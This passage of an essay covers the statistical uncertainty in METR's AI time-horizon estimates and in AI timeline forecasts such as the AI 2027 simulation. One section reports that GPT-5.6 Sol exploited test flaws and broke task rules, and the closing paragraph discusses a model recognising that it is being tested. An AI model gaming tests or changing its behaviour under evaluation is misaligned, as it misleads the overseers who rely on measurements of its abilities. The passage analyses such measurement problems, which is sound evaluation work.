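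Their selection method builds a panel by repeatedly adding the model whose answers add the most information about the right answer. On medical questions, general knowledge questions and film reviews, it did better than picking the most accurate models. To use it, an evaluator needs questions with known answers that resemble the ones the panel will answer, because models that make different mistakes on medical exams may make the same mistakes elsewhere.

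## Error bars and modelling choices in measures of AI capability

Evaluators who test a single AI model have no panel whose members could share a mistake, but their result still depends on a statistical model as well as on the AI model's answers. They usually calculate the published error bars on the assumption that the statistical model is right. A prominent example is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. The best-known estimates appear in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page where the research organisation reports its tests of new models.

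### From test results to a time horizon

In January 2026, METR expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and they take people from a second to more than 20 hours. For most tasks, METR paid skilled professionals to do the work and took the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For the rest, it relied mainly on experts' estimates of how long the task would take. An AI model usually attempts each task six to eight times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

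METR then fits a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and the fit chooses h and β separately for each AI model. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50 percent, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for a success rate of 80 percent gives

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

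If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% time horizon is about 1.2 hours. These values are close to METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The fit selects the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The tasks come from about 80 families of similar problems, and METR weights each task by 1/√(number of tasks in its family). A family of 16 tasks therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

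METR calculates an interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then resamples the tasks in each family and the attempts at each task in the same way, and refits the curve. After many repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval.

This interval covers chance variation in individual attempts and in which tasks METR included. It does not cover uncertainty about the shape of the curve, the human completion times or the scoring rules, because the bootstrap keeps all three fixed in every repetition. The bootstrap also cannot draw a kind of task that the suite lacks, just as a climate ensemble cannot show a feedback that all its models omit.

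The intervals are still wide. METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A main author of the original time horizon paper wrote for METR that the true value could be 3.5 or 6.5 hours for all they knew. The critique *You’re gonna need a bigger boat* objects that such intervals fail to separate models whose abilities obviously differ.

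Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, as the METR author points out, because the models attempt the same tasks. If two estimates have errors with variance σ² and correlation ρ on a logarithmic scale, the error of their difference has variance

2σ²(1 − ρ)

If the errors in two AI models' estimated time horizons each have variance σ² and a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference between the estimates is 0.4σ², compared with 2σ² for independent errors. Shared error makes the average of a climate ensemble less accurate, but it partly cancels when two AI models are compared, because an unusually easy set of tasks lengthens both estimated horizons.

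### Other reasonable estimates for Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method that had made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 percent. A METR researcher then tested how much modelling choices mattered, mainly on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time. The table gives the researcher's estimates, except for the last column, which follows from how the bootstrap works.

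| Source of uncertainty | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons | In the interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction | Yes |
| Shape of the success curve | Down by up to 35% | No |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually small, but down 40% for Opus 4.6 | Partly, as a choice of tasks |
| Errors in human times | Perhaps down 30%, possibly 0 to 60% | No |

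The shape of the curve matters because AI models occasionally fail at very easy tasks. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a slope β of 0.6, the formula gives a 1.9 percent chance of failing a one-minute task. With a β of 1, the chance is only 0.14 percent, so a few such failures make the steeper curve very unlikely and shift the fit to a shallower one. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it provides little data to correct the curve for long tasks. A shallow curve tends to understate the 80% horizon and overstate the 50% horizon.

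When a researcher changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 to 9 hours, even though its record had improved.

The alternative methods included a single slope for all AI models, a 99.5% ceiling on the chance of success, curves that allow more failures on easy tasks, and moving averages with no fixed shape. Estimates from the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon and about 2 for its 80% horizon. They differed less for most other models.

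The researcher compared the methods by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The curve with a single slope predicted best, though most of the others did about equally well. METR's figures imply that this curve gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, well below the official 11 hours 59 minutes.

Public tasks may be a problem because a developer could have trained its model on their solutions. Excluding them lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10 percent. Almost all of Opus 4.6's drop came from a few machine-learning tasks on which it did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and the researcher suspects the result mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect a horizon estimate.

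Errors in the human times probably inflate the horizons of the best models, because the longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates. About 80 percent of individual measured times are within a factor of three of the true length, and about 80 percent of estimates are within a factor of four. To correct for these errors, the researcher added more random error to the times, measured how much the horizon grew, and extrapolated back to times with no error. This reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is very uncertain, because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon.

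The researcher concluded that reasonable choices generally leave the results within METR's very wide intervals, and that task selection is the largest source of uncertainty. But the changes mostly lowered the 50% horizon, so their effects do not cancel out. When the analysis used only private tasks and corrected for errors in human times, four versions of the curve gave Opus 4.6 a horizon between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes, less than half the official figure. Someone who uses only the central estimate could therefore be misled, even if the interval is wide enough to include these results.

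### When a model breaks the rules

In June 2026, a scoring choice had a much larger effect on the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In some attempts, the model exploited flaws in the test or used methods the task did not allow. METR detected this more often than for any public model it had tested with the same basic software. It reported results for three ways of treating these attempts.

| Treatment of rule-breaking attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
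|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. The first interval, which counts rule-breaking as failure, allows for chance variation in the tasks and attempts, and it contains neither of the other two estimates. The upper limit for the second treatment, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the rule-breaking attempts removed all the data on several long tasks, and long tasks provide the most information about a capable model's horizon.

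Each treatment has a weakness. Counting the attempts as failures underestimates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it did not do. Leaving them out assumes it would have done about as well on those tasks as its other results suggest.

METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly more capable than other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the published report, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

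The length of the available tasks also limits what can be measured reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, to its tracker in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. Two of the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are far above 16 hours.

### Four growth curves with the same past

Forecasts of future AI models also need an assumption about how time horizons grow. METR fits an exponential curve, which has a constant doubling time, but the estimate of that time depends on the tasks. With the January 2026 task suite, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, because horizon estimates for older models went down and those for newer models went up.

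*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, tested other growth curves. It used item response theory, an exam-scoring method that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the students are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks. Difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, but two tasks of the same length can still differ in difficulty.

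The reanalysis then fitted four curves to ability over time. In the linear version, ability rises steadily, which makes the time horizon grow exponentially. The quadratic and power-law versions allow the growth to speed up, and the saturating version levels off. All four fitted the past data about equally well, but their forecasts differed. The table gives the average date at which the 50% horizon reaches each length, with 95% ranges in brackets.

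| Curve for ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

For a horizon of 125 years, the quadratic curve's average date is 18 months before the start of the linear curve's range. A reader who saw only the linear forecast would see a range of little more than two years and would not learn that a curve with a similar fit almost never reaches that horizon. The reanalysis acknowledges that each curve's own range is also too narrow, because it treats the human times as exact.

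A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would probably favour the linear curve or one that accelerates slightly. When the reanalysis added the older models, the four curves still fitted about equally well, although none matched a visible change of pace in the record. METR had earlier found that an exponential fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That result is evidence against some extreme shapes, but it does not distinguish an exponential from a curve that bends gently away from it.

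The discussion also showed that the 80% time horizon is ambiguous. It could describe a model's success on a task of average difficulty for its length, or on a random task of that length. The second definition gives a shorter horizon because some tasks are much harder than their length suggests. For one recent model, the reanalysis put the horizon at around 110 minutes by the first definition and 5 minutes by the second, compared with METR's figure of 42 minutes.

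The reanalysis originally claimed that METR used the first definition, but its author withdrew this after METR staff explained their method. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model using the second definition. It gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, not several times shorter. The statistician suggested that the two models differed in how they treated tasks without measured human times.

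### The AI 2027 simulation

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI becoming superintelligent in 2027. It supports that date with a simulation of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the simulation's two methods extends METR's 80% time horizons until they reach the length such a system would need.

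Each run of the simulation draws random values for quantities such as the current doubling time and the required horizon. Many runs together produce a distribution of dates. In climate modelling terms, this is largely a perturbed-parameter ensemble, although the structure also varies to a limited extent because the runs are divided among exponential, faster and slower growth.

The pseudonymous physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, argued that the assumed form of the faster growth largely drives the result. In those runs, each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, infinitely many doublings take

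T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

With the authors' central value of 4.5 months for T, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. The table shows how long it takes to reach ten working years, or 20,000 hours, which was one author's estimate of the horizon required. The calculation leaves out the simulation's extra speed-up from AI's help with research.

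| Horizon at the start | Constant doubling time | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

Starting from a horizon 60 billion times shorter delays the result by only eight months under the faster curve. When a Reddit user made this change in the actual simulation, the most likely date was still in mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035. The original simulation held the 10 percent fixed in every run, so its spread left out uncertainty about one of its most influential numbers.

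titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. They matched the past almost equally well, but one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. Six curves based on different stories about AI progress put the superhuman coder anywhere from 2026 to 2035, or never.

### The authors' reply and later models

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agrees that many curves fit the past. It still defends faster-than-exponential growth, and says the model should have given such growth more than its 45 percent weight. One reason it gives is that an AI system that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. Another is that long tasks depend heavily on general skills such as planning and correcting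 mistakes, so progress in those skills should make later doublings of the horizon easier.

They reply to the nanosecond example that a much less capable AI system should also have a longer current doubling time, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also move the whole curve to a later date. This is a reasonable defence of the curve, but it doesn't establish how quickly the doublings get easier.

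Eli Lifland, one of the authors, tried to estimate from his experience of coding projects how the time per doubling of the horizon changes. Comparing tasks that take hours with tasks that take weeks implied that each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, while comparing weeks with years implied 0.7. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon would become infinite after about 64 months at a ratio of 0.93 and after 15 months at 0.7. Lifland does not regard these estimates as strong evidence.

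Lifland and his co-authors corrected an error that titotal had found in the code, which moved the median date nine months later. Together, the corrections they made after criticism from titotal and another reader, and a few smaller ones of their own, moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 percent. They maintain that an imperfect model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone.

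The AI Futures Project replaced the simulation with its *AI Futures Model* in December 2025. The new model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier one had. The project attributes this mainly to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, and says that such improvements changed its views more than new data did. The spread of the earlier simulation's results could not have measured this error, because all its runs modelled the speedup in the older way.

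METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It points out that changing only the parameter for how quickly doublings get easier can move the AI Futures Model's date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

### What carries over from climate science

The comparison with climate science is an inference from these cases, not a claim by METR or the AI Futures Project. One practice that carries over is varying a model's structure as well as its numbers. METR did this by trying different success curves, and the reanalysis did it with different growth curves. But the curves in each test use largely the same tasks and human times, so they could agree even if those were wrong. METR's test was more informative when it changed the curve, the tasks and the human times together.

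Climate scientists also report projections separately for each emissions scenario. METR similarly reported separate figures for its three treatments of rule-breaking. Averaging its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, with "over 270" hours counted as 270, would give about 117 hours, which does not correspond to any of the three treatments. Forecasters can likewise report a date for each growth curve, and combine the dates only if they can justify the weights.

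Forecasters can also state their confidence separately from an interval, as the IPCC does with its confidence scale. METR gave an interval for GPT-5.6 Sol and then said that the estimate was not robust. Lifland moved the new model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032 for his own forecast, mainly to allow for unknown faults in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. These adjustments are personal judgements, but readers can see how much they changed the model's results.

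Different results from the same tests may also deserve different levels of confidence. The METR author who discussed the intervals for Opus 4.5 trusts the long-run doubling time more than any single horizon. METR's tasks vary in length by a factor of about 10,000, so even a fairly large error in one model's horizon barely changes the trend. This argument supports the estimate of past growth, but it doesn't show that the same growth will continue.

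### Where the comparison fails

Unlike climate scientists, who can observe the twenty-first century only once, evaluators can test an AI model again on new tasks. When METR expanded its task suite in January 2026, it published old and new estimates of the 50% time horizon for seven models. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent, and that for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. Six of the seven new estimates were within the old 95% intervals, and the seventh was just below its interval. This is encouraging, but most of the tasks were the same, so it tests the intervals less strongly than an entirely new suite would.

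Retesting also has practical limits. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 earlier models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of them. A full evaluation takes at least one or two weeks, and developers may release a better model before METR has enough long tasks to measure the last one. Only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more had measured human times. Each new AI model may fail differently from the last, so past errors are a weaker guide than in weather forecasting.

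New tasks help only if they resemble the work people care about. METR found that time horizons for using a computer's graphical interface were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. Most of its tasks are also self-contained and have clear success criteria, while much real work requires background knowledge and contact with other people. The bootstrap cannot measure these differences because it only resamples the tasks METR already has.

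An AI model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, a problem that does not arise with the climate. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, though this does not show that its results would have been different in ordinary use. If a model does change its behaviour whenever it recognises a test, the error could affect old and new tasks alike, and adding more tasks would narrow the interval without correcting the error.
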